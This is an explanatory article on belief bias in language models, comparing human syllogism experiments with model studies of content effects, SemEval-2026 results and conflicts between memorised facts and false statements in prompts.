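# Belief bias in language models and the competition between memorised knowledge and stated premises

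## What are belief bias and knowledge conflict?

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because its conclusion is unbelievable. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1920s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show it too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that both models and people tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed from the premises.

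One proposed explanation is that facts a language model learned in training compete with the information in the prompt and may interfere with it. Researchers have studied this interference mostly with prompts that contradict a well-known fact, such as one stating that London is the capital of Poland. It is less clear whether their findings also explain mistakes in logic, and the answer depends largely on what "interfere" means.

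### Validity, soundness and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity depends only on form, so an argument with absurd premises can be valid. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, which guarantees a true conclusion. Plausibility, or believability, applies to single statements. A statement is plausible if it is true or believable in the actual world. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, treat plausibility as binary and count a statement as plausible if it is factually true.

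In everyday life people mostly care whether an argument is sound. When the conclusion is obviously false, they can correctly infer that the argument is unsound without checking its steps, because no sound argument has a false conclusion. But they can't infer from the false conclusion alone whether the argument is valid.

An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be believable or unbelievable, which gives four combinations. The arguments below are based on the cigarette examples in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), with slightly plainer wording.

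| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

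An argument can be valid and have a believable conclusion. For example, if no cigarette is cheap, then a cheap addictive thing, such as a cup of coffee, is not a cigarette, so at least one addictive thing is not a cigarette.

*Valid and unbelievable.* The same reasoning can lead to a conclusion that few people believe. If nothing addictive is cheap and this cigarette is cheap, then this cigarette is not addictive. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept that conclusion, even if they find it unbelievable.

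The *invalid and believable* argument concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is true, but it does not follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and the cheap ones contained no nicotine, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false, because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

In the invalid and unbelievable case, the premises are true and the conclusion is false if all cigarettes are expensive and addictive and cheap coffee is also addictive. This is more or less how things are in the actual world.

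Logic and belief agree in two of these cells. They conflict in the other two, where a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid argument has a believable one. The arguments in those two cells have the same premises.

### The classic human experiment

Evidence for belief bias was already decades old in 1983, but much of it was weak. The psychologist Revlin offered a rival explanation for many of the errors, which was that people misread the premises. When they hear "All A are B", they also assume that "All B are A". Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the form "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped, so this misreading could not cause errors. They also had 32 other people rate how believable the conclusions were.

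In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each solved four problems, one from each cell and each on a different topic. The premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words that resembled a news item. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments varied the conditions. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that participants accepted.

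| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In Experiment 1, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid. From the same kind of premises, they accepted a believable but invalid conclusion twice as often as a valid but unbelievable one (92% against 46%).

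That 92% is the most extreme figure of the three, and it comes from 24 answers. Lampinen and colleagues' summary of the study says that people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, but the rate was about two thirds in the two larger experiments. The bias still appeared in all four groups in Experiment 2, including one that saw only the premises, without a passage, and one that did not have to explain its answers. Experiment 3 tightened the instructions to "if, and only if" the conclusion follows, and acceptance of invalid but believable conclusions hardly differed from Experiment 2. Evans and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the task could not explain the effect.

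Bertolazzi and colleagues later devised a measure of belief bias for language models, the content effect (CE), which also works on these human data. It averages two gaps in accuracy:

CE = ½ × [(accuracy on valid believable − accuracy on valid unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid unbelievable − accuracy on invalid believable)]

Because rejecting an invalid argument counts as correct, the CE equals the average difference in acceptance between believable and unbelievable conclusions. A CE of 0 means believability has no influence, and a CE of 1 means it determines every answer. In Experiment 1, the differences are 0.46 and 0.84, which average to a CE of 0.65. The CE is roughly 0.4 in Experiment 2 and roughly 0.5 in Experiment 3.

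The second gap is larger than the first in every experiment, which means belief has a larger effect when the argument is invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues name two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. An invalid conclusion is usually compatible with its premises, and a person who sees no contradiction may judge it by belief.

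In think-aloud data from Evans and colleagues, participants who mentioned only the conclusion sided with belief about equally often in the two conditions where belief and logic conflicted (70% for valid, unbelievable arguments and 73% for invalid, believable ones). Those who worked from the premises to the conclusion sided with belief in 30% of the valid cases but 54% of the invalid ones. Even people who reasoned in the right order had particular trouble with a true conclusion that did not follow, which fits poorly with selective scrutiny as the full explanation. The materials may have contributed. Raters put the "true" conclusions near the top of the believability scale but the "false" ones only about a point below its midpoint, so belief may have influenced participants more when the argument was invalid and believable.

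### When the prompt contradicts memory

A language model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it has learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt states something that contradicts this knowledge. The standard example comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*:

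> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?

"Warsaw" is the memorised answer, supported by the model's weights, and "London" is the in-context answer, supported by the prompt. The example consists of only one false sentence and one question, so it is easy to repeat with other countries and cities. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) extends the comparison to 31 models and a wider range of topics.

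The prompt does not settle which answer is correct. Yu and colleagues call the task "ambiguous" and say that the model should follow the prompt if a user wants to update outdated information, but not if someone has planted a falsehood. The Plymouth students were explicitly told to take the passage as true, but a model that answers "Warsaw" was not, so its answer is not a reasoning error in the way that accepting an invalid argument is.

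### Two versions of the hypothesis

The idea that memory competes with the premises can mean two different things.

In the *override* version, a memorised fact displaces a stated premise. For example, the prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, but the model's weights favour Warsaw, so it answers as though the premise were missing. In the *conflation* version, the model is asked whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but its answer depends on whether the conclusion is true according to its memorised knowledge. This can happen without any memorised fact displacing a premise.

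The override version is a direct case of knowledge conflict, since the Poland prompt does little more than set a premise against a stored fact. Knowledge conflict can also occur in one cell of the four-cell design, valid arguments with false conclusions. Evans and colleagues point out that such an argument must have a false premise or premises with incompatible suppositions. A valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive therefore needs a premise like "no addictive things are cheap", which can contradict what a model has memorised. If the stored fact displaces that premise, the conclusion no longer follows, and the model wrongly rejects the argument.

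The invalid and believable cell contains arguments such as "some dogs are labradors, some dogs are brown, so some labradors are brown". Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the brown dogs might all have been poodles. Memory contradicts nothing in this argument, so there is nothing to override, and a model that accepts it must be going wrong in some other way. Conflation would explain the error, as would a milder process that resembles part of Revlin's theory, in which long-term memory supplies more information than the premises contain. A reader who silently adds "some labradors are brown" to the premises is judging a different argument, which is valid.

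Conflation can explain errors in both conflict cells, while override can explain them only in the cell where the human bias is weaker. The same model could still do both. A valid argument with false premises and a true conclusion would help to distinguish them: all cats are fish, all fish are mammals, so all cats are mammals. Override predicts that a model will tend to reject this argument because its memory contradicts both premises, while conflation predicts that the model will accept it. Experiments that vary only the believability of the conclusion cannot distinguish the two.

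### How researchers look inside a model

Evidence about either version comes largely from studying the models' internals with a handful of methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods in detail. The explanation below is enough to understand the experiments.

**The residual stream.** A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. The residual stream is this running total:

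stream after layer 10 = stream after layer 9 + attention output of layer 10 + MLP output of layer 10

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and researchers associate it with retrieving stored facts. The final vector is the sum of what every component adds, so researchers can examine how much each one contributed.

**Attention heads.** An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At each position, it computes weights over the positions so far, which determine how much it copies from each. At the end of the Poland prompt, one head might put most of its weight on "London" and copy that city to the position where the model predicts the answer. Another might put most of its weight on "Poland" and copy what the model has stored about the country, including Warsaw. A head whose output raises the score of the in-context answer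 is a context head, and one whose output raises the score of the memorised answer is a memory head.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison produces one number, called a **logit**. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

In a toy model, each vector holds two numbers, the logit for London and the logit for Warsaw. The stream starts at (0.5, 0.5), a context head in an early layer adds (2, 0), and a memory head in a late layer adds (0, 3). The total is (2.5, 3.5). Warsaw leads by 1, which gives it a probability of about 73% if these are the only two candidates. This lead is the *logit difference* between the two answers, and it can also be calculated for a single head. The memory head contributes 3 toward Warsaw, and the context head contributes 2 toward London. Yu and colleagues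 made this calculation for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, a small open model.

**The logit lens** reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last, by applying the final comparison to the stream at that point. In the toy model, a reading between the two heads gives (2.5, 0.5), which favours London, although the model's final answer is Warsaw. Barez and colleagues warn that intermediate layers may hold information in a different format from the one the final step reads. The lens also shows only what a researcher can read from the stream, not whether later layers use it.

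**Activation patching.** To find out whether a component affects the answer, researchers run the model on a second prompt, save the component's output, and insert it into the first run. The effect is the difference that this makes to some score:

effect = score in the original run − score in the patched run

Suppose the second prompt asks about France. The memory head adds support for Paris but none for London or Warsaw, so its contribution in the toy model is (0, 0). Replacing the head's contribution in the Poland run with this one lowers the total to (2.5, 0.5). If the score is Warsaw's logit minus London's, it drops from 1 to −2, so the head's effect is 3.

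**Ablation** means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with its average over many prompts, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. If the memory head adds (0, 1) on an average prompt, replacing its output with that average gives (2.5, 1.5), a smaller change than removing it altogether. If ablation destroys a behaviour, the component was necessary for it. A behaviour that survives ablation is weaker evidence that the component doesn't matter, because real models often have several routes to the same answer.

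**Steering vectors.** A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. The usual recipe is a difference in means. Bertolazzi and colleagues record the stream just before the model labels an argument, average it over all the arguments that the model calls valid, and subtract the average over those that it calls invalid:

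validity vector = average stream for "valid" − average stream for "invalid"

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it should push the model toward "valid", and subtracting it toward "invalid". The groups are based on the model's answers rather than the correct ones, because the aim is to capture what the model treats as valid, including its mistakes.

Applying the same method to true and false statements gives a plausibility vector, which researchers can use to test the conflation version. If a model mistakes truth for validity, adding this vector while the model judges an argument should move its verdict toward "valid". Barez and colleagues advise some caution with such results, since an added vector can disturb several things at once and produce the expected answer through an unintended mechanism. A direction that changes the verdict when researchers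 add it may also have little influence on the model's judgement without that intervention.

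## How strong is belief bias in language models?

The Plymouth students had a content effect of between about 0.4 and 0.65. Two open models that Bertolazzi and colleagues report in detail had effects of 0.35 and 0.21 when they had to answer at once, and less than 0.1 when they could write out their reasoning first. The best models of 2025 make almost no mistakes on short syllogisms. Some published figures overstate the bias because they also count a model's general tendency to call arguments invalid, whatever their content.

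### The first comparisons with people

Lampinen and colleagues released their study in 2022 and published a journal version in 2024. The later version compares people with five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems for three tasks, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

In the easiest task, people and models completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true, or "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise. Although this task is close to a knowledge conflict, both groups mostly picked the answer that followed, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy.

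Syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models solved them more accurately when belief and logic agreed. Believable conclusions influenced answers more than unbelievable ones did. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of most people and models depended more on the logic. This asymmetry was significant in people and three of the models, but absent in Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2. People and models also tended to get the same problems wrong, even among problems in the same condition.

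The last task was the Wason selection task, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People usually find an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers harder than a familiar one, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. People and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed a weaker trend. This content effect isn't quite belief bias, because an arbitrary rule is unfamiliar rather than unbelievable.

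Other studies from 2024 also found that models favour believable conclusions. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, an earlier paper by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi found this preference when models chose among several possible conclusions. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) used NeuBAROCO, a set of problems adapted from Japanese psychological tests. On the English multiple-choice problems, GPT-3.5 got 72.5% right when every statement fitted common sense and 25% when at least one did not, while GPT-4 got 90% and 80%.

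The size of that first gap is hard to interpret. Most of it disappeared in Japanese, where GPT-3.5 scored 40% and 35% on the same two groups of problems. People who took the Japanese test did better on the problems that clashed with common sense (59.7% against 51.2%). NeuBAROCO also counts a problem as clashing if only a premise is unbelievable, so readers cannot tell from its scores whether a model ignored a false premise or judged the argument by its conclusion.

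### The content effect, with and without written reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues varied only the conclusion's plausibility and the argument's validity. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and covered all 64 combinations of premises. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for two of the models.

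| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.00 | 98.67 | 97.33 | 95.31 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.92 | 93.10 | 60.92 | 92.50 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.50 | 86.64 | 90.83 | 99.10 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.04 | 100.00 | 97.06 | 99.90 |
| **Content effect** | **0.348** | **0.096** | **0.213** | **0.014** |

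For the direct answers of Qwen2.5-32B, the calculation is:

CE = ½ × [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ × (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348

A believable conclusion made this model about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid". Chain of thought removed nearly three quarters of the effect in Qwen2.5-32B and almost all of it in Qwen3-14B. (The rounded accuracies for Qwen3-14B give 0.018 rather than the published 0.014, a negligible difference.) Across all ten models, the content effect was significantly lower with chain of thought.

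Belief influenced both Qwen models more when the argument was valid, whereas it influenced the students more when the argument was invalid. The difference between valid and invalid arguments was largest in Qwen3-14B. When answering directly, it lost 36 points on valid arguments if the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 6 points on invalid arguments if the conclusion was believable. Its typical mistake was therefore to reject a valid argument with a false conclusion, which is the only kind of mistake the override version can explain. Conflation can also explain it if the model has a general bias towards answering "invalid".

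### Fourteen models from eight developers

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested a wider range of models, from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. The researchers started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with invented words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed, minus its accuracy when they conflicted.

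Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Among those twelve, the gap ranged from about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B to 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The other two models did better when logic and belief conflicted.

However, the two groups of problems had different proportions of valid arguments. Poddar and colleagues counted problems with invented words as unbelievable, and these made up half of the set. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems in the "agree" group were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were valid. A model that answers "invalid" to almost everything will therefore do well on the "agree" group and badly on the "conflict" group, even if believability does not affect its answers.

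Their published figures are enough to calculate the size of this effect. The last column below gives the gap each model would show if it accepted the same overall share of valid and invalid arguments but ignored believability.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Invalid arguments accepted (%) | Reported gap (points) | Gap without any belief bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 2 | +46.9 | +43 |
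| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 9 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43 | 0.3 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87 | 9 | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 0 | +1.4 | +1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 | 0 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 54 | −13.7 | −25 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking's whole gap comes from answering "valid" too rarely, so it is not evidence against the idea that reasoning models resist belief bias. Most of Llama 3.2 3B's gap has the same cause. Gemma 3 27B has the opposite problem. It labels more than half of the invalid arguments "valid", which should by itself produce a gap of about −25 points, so its reported gap of −13.7 points implies a belief bias of about 11 points. Over all 14 models, this imbalance accounts for about 7 points of the 10.8-point gap.

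Parameter count explains little of the variation in either column. Llama 3.3 70B has a larger reported gap than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (31.6 points against 12.9), and GPT-OSS-20B has almost none. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps, and Poddar and colleagues conclude that architecture and training matter more than size. But their models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

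The evidence on reasoning training is also mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, which both reason before they answer, got over 99% of the problems right. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which has no built-in reasoning step, still got 96% right. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3-Next. The Thinking version accepted almost no invalid arguments, while the Instruct version accepted about 29% of them. But the Thinking version also rejected most of the valid ones, and its overall accuracy was lower (72.7% against 79.4%).

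Asking the models to think step by step made no significant difference to which problems they solved. However, Poddar and colleagues' prompt also told the models to respond with exactly one word, so a model without a separate reasoning phase could not write out its steps. The finding therefore does not necessarily contradict the result with Qwen2.5-32B.

The newest models in their study date from 2025, and none of the studies discussed here measured belief bias in a leading model from 2026. Such a test would need harder problems, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already got 99.6% of these right.

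### SemEval-2026 Task 11

The largest coordinated test so far was a January 2026 competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks for language technology. The organisers asked teams to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid without being influenced by plausibility. Two of the four subtasks were in English and two covered 12 languages. In one subtask of each pair, systems also had to separate relevant premises from irrelevant ones.

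The training data consisted of 960 English syllogisms in four nearly equal groups. In one, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion that every canine is a mammal is true but does not follow from the premises.

The organisers ranked systems by a combined score. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the formula for the English validity subtask:

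combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Kartáč and colleagues' system had an accuracy of 95.29% and a content effect of 3.21 percentage points, so its score was 95.29 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + 3.21)), or about 39. It ranked 19th of 35.

Several top systems made no mistakes on some subtasks, but we can learn little from their methods about the bias of a general-purpose language model. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report placing first with a score of 100 on three subtasks. They trained small text classifiers on thousands of artificial syllogisms, some with meaningless terms. But on the hardest subtask, which combined 12 languages with irrelevant premises, they scored 37.78 and came sixth. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also scored 100 on the English validity subtask, with a program that extracted the form of each argument and looked it up in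 a table of the 24 valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar strategy of reducing arguments to their structure.

Teams that relied more on language models had lower scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that replaced real things with abstract placeholders, and scored 44.86 with an accuracy of 96.34%. The small models in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), trained on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation, scored 27.80.

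Kartáč and colleagues' side experiments are more informative about language models than the ranking. When asked to judge 500 of the training syllogisms directly, Qwen3 4B had an accuracy of 84% and a content effect of 14.67. When the model only translated the sentences into logical formulas and a theorem prover (a program that checks whether a conclusion follows) judged the arguments, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.28. The model could represent most of the arguments correctly, even though it often misjudged them.

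Chain of thought was less reliable in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) than in the earlier Qwen results. Akinfaderin and Diallo tried several prompts on three models. The lowest average content effect came from a short request to identify the logical structure first. But for Llama 4 Maverick, adding step-by-step reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt raised the effect from 3.83 to 10.11, even though one of those examples included a warning about the bias.

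Small differences in the ranking mean little. The English test set had only 191 syllogisms, and the competition's content effect averages absolute differences between groups, so random errors cannot cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues derive the content effect to expect from a system with no bias at all:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (πN))

Here *a* is the system's accuracy as a fraction and *N* is the number of problems per group. With 98% accuracy and 48 problems per group, the result is about 2.3, enough to cut the combined score to less than half of a perfect system's. In their simulations, only four submissions to this subtask had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce. Some of the counted errors may also be correct answers scored against wrong labels. They traced ten of their system's 21 mistakes on the training examples to such labels.

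### Response bias or weaker discrimination?

Another problem with the competition's content effect is that half of it measures whether accuracy differs between valid and invalid arguments, which can happen without any influence from belief. The other half measures whether accuracy differs between believable and unbelievable conclusions, as in Bertolazzi and colleagues' version.

In one of Akinfaderin and Diallo's setups, a language model extracted the structure of each argument and a theorem prover judged whether it was valid. Extraction errors usually broke the chain of reasoning in valid arguments, so the system rejected about half of them, but it judged nearly all the invalid ones correctly. Believability made almost no difference. The competition's formula nevertheless gives this system a content effect of 26.28 out of 100, while Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives about −0.02 on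 a scale with a maximum of 1.

Their formula avoids this problem by comparing only arguments with the same validity, but it can't separate two ways belief might affect a verdict. A believable conclusion might make a model more likely to answer "valid" whether or not the argument is valid, or it might make the model worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Psychologists have debated the same question about people. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that human belief bias is a response bias, meaning that belief changes how readily people say "valid".

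Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each argument produces some amount of apparent support, and that the reasoner answers "valid" if the support is above a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average support for valid and invalid arguments:

discrimination = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

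Suppose valid arguments have an average support of 1 and invalid ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reasoner with a threshold of 0 accepts 84% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones. Now suppose the threshold drops to −1 for believable conclusions and rises to 1 for unbelievable ones. The reasoner then accepts 98% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and 50% of valid and 2% of invalid arguments when it is unbelievable. The content effect is 0.48, although discrimination is 2 for both kinds of conclusion.

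If a false conclusion instead causes the reasoner to lose a premise, the threshold could stay at 0 while the average support for valid arguments falls from 1 to 0. The reasoner would then accept only 50% of valid arguments instead of 84%, and would judge invalid arguments as before. The content effect would be 0.17, all of it from valid arguments, and discrimination would fall from 2 to 1. The override version predicts roughly this pattern, while a simple form of conflation predicts a moving threshold.

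Applying the formula to the direct answers of the two Qwen models suggests a mixture:

| | Discrimination, believable | Discrimination, unbelievable | Shift in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

When an argument's conclusion was unbelievable, both models needed much more support to call the argument valid, and they were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, especially Qwen3-14B. The students in Evans and colleagues' second experiment were better at telling them apart when the conclusion was unbelievable. By the same calculation, their discrimination was about 1.4 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.7 for believable ones.

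These estimates are rough. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion, and an acceptance rate of 100% has no finite z-score, so the figure of 2.9 depends on counting half an error where there were none. The formula also assumes that support varies equally for valid and invalid arguments. If it doesn't, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination.

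Checking that assumption requires acceptance rates at several thresholds. Researchers usually get these from people by asking how confident they are. Poddar and colleagues argue that the objection does not apply to their models, which gave one-word answers without confidence ratings. But a one-word answer still depends on a threshold, and without ratings the threshold is harder to locate. For a language model, the probability it assigns to "valid" could serve as the rating.

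## What do models answer when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact?

The override version of the hypothesis requires memorised facts to displace what a prompt states. They sometimes do, but how often depends heavily on the prompt. When a prompt names the wrong capital for a country, the open model Qwen3-14B prefers the real capital in 0% of cases with one wording of the question and 95% with another.

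### From edited passages to a single false sentence

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping one name in a passage for another. In their example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers that it fought Germany. They used T5, a Google model that they had trained to answer questions from a passage, and kept only the questions that it got right with the original text. Their measure is the memorisation ratio:

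memorisation ratio = memorised answers ÷ (memorised answers + in-context answers)

The ratio excludes the many answers that matched neither source. A model trained on one set of questions gave the memorised answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The first model had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions to 2.6%.

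Swapping a name can leave clues in the rest of the passage that the new name is wrong, such as a mention of the Washington Monument in a text that calls London the capital of the USA. To avoid this, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write fluent passages from scratch supporting the opposing answer. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the memorised answer, the memorisation ratio on simple factual questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2.

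With one passage on each side, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, although 43% is slightly below half. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 83% when it came last.

Yu and colleagues reduced the passage to one false sentence about a capital, partly to make it easier to look for memory heads and context heads. They paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time. It gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in its training data. It was also less likely to repeat a common city from the prompt, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir.

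### The same test on 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated this experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* with 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and added five other kinds of fact from ParaConflict, the dataset built for *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). The models received plain text without the usual chat formatting. When generating an answer, they could write at most ten tokens, so even the reasoning models had no room to reason.

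A prompt can contradict a memorised fact only if the model has memorised it, so Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without a false statement in front of it. Across all six kinds of fact, the share of correct answers rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and reached 78% in the best Ministral-3 base model. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on questions about who wrote a book, so when one of them repeats a false author from the prompt, the prompt isn't overriding a memorised answer. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered 85% or more of those questions correctly.

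The next table shows how often the models gave the memorised answer despite the false statement, and how strongly this correlated with their size. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares two rankings, so it would be 1 if every larger model gave the memorised answer more often than every smaller one.

| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorised answers, average (%) | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
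| World capitals | 47,299 | 30 | +0.48 |
| Athletes' sports | 532 | 22 | +0.80 |
| Authors of books | 500 | 18 | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7 | +0.77 |
| Company founders | 203 | 7 | +0.81 |
| Official languages | 193 | 58 | +0.43 |
| All | | 24 | +0.53 |

Larger models gave more memorised answers for every kind of fact. But Fouilhé and colleagues did not remove the facts that a model hadn't memorised, so the pooled correlation of +0.53 combines two effects. Larger models have memorised more facts, and they may also be more likely to answer with a memorised fact when the prompt contradicts it. Only the second effect is about competition. The correlation is weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models had memorised, so much of the stronger correlations probably arises only because larger models have memorised more facts.

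Longpre and colleagues provide better evidence that larger models rely more on memory, since they tested each model only on questions it could answer. The memorisation ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, but only on questions that resembled the training data. When a prompt contains flipped labels, however, larger models follow the prompt more than smaller ones do.

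The trend also differs between families. For the Qwen3 base models, the correlation averages +0.85 across the six kinds of fact. The post-trained Qwen3 models show almost no correlation for capitals (+0.14). Larger Pythia models gave fewer memorised answers about company headquarters. Each family has only three to seven models of different sizes, so these figures are rough.

### Common countries and post-training

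Yu and colleagues' frequency effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models and weaker in another seven. Pythia-12b gave the memorised capital for 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most-mentioned tenth. Fouilhé and colleagues used general word frequencies to estimate how often each country is mentioned, because most developers don't publish their training data.

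The clearest exceptions are the larger Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may store even rarely mentioned countries well because they were trained on so much text. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia. The amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen3 base models were trained on just as much, and the 4-billion-parameter model shows one of the strongest frequency effects (from 2% to 66%).

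A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorised capital for at most 2.4% of prompts in any frequency group, which left hardly any room for a difference between groups. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to Qwen3-32B, which gave the memorised capital for 9% to 16% of prompts. It does not explain the result for the 14-billion-parameter base model, which gave memorised answers to between 21% and 32% of prompts in every group, with no upward trend.

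Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and 5 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. Some changes were much larger than these averages. On questions about who wrote a book, the share fell by 59.8 points from base model to assistant in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

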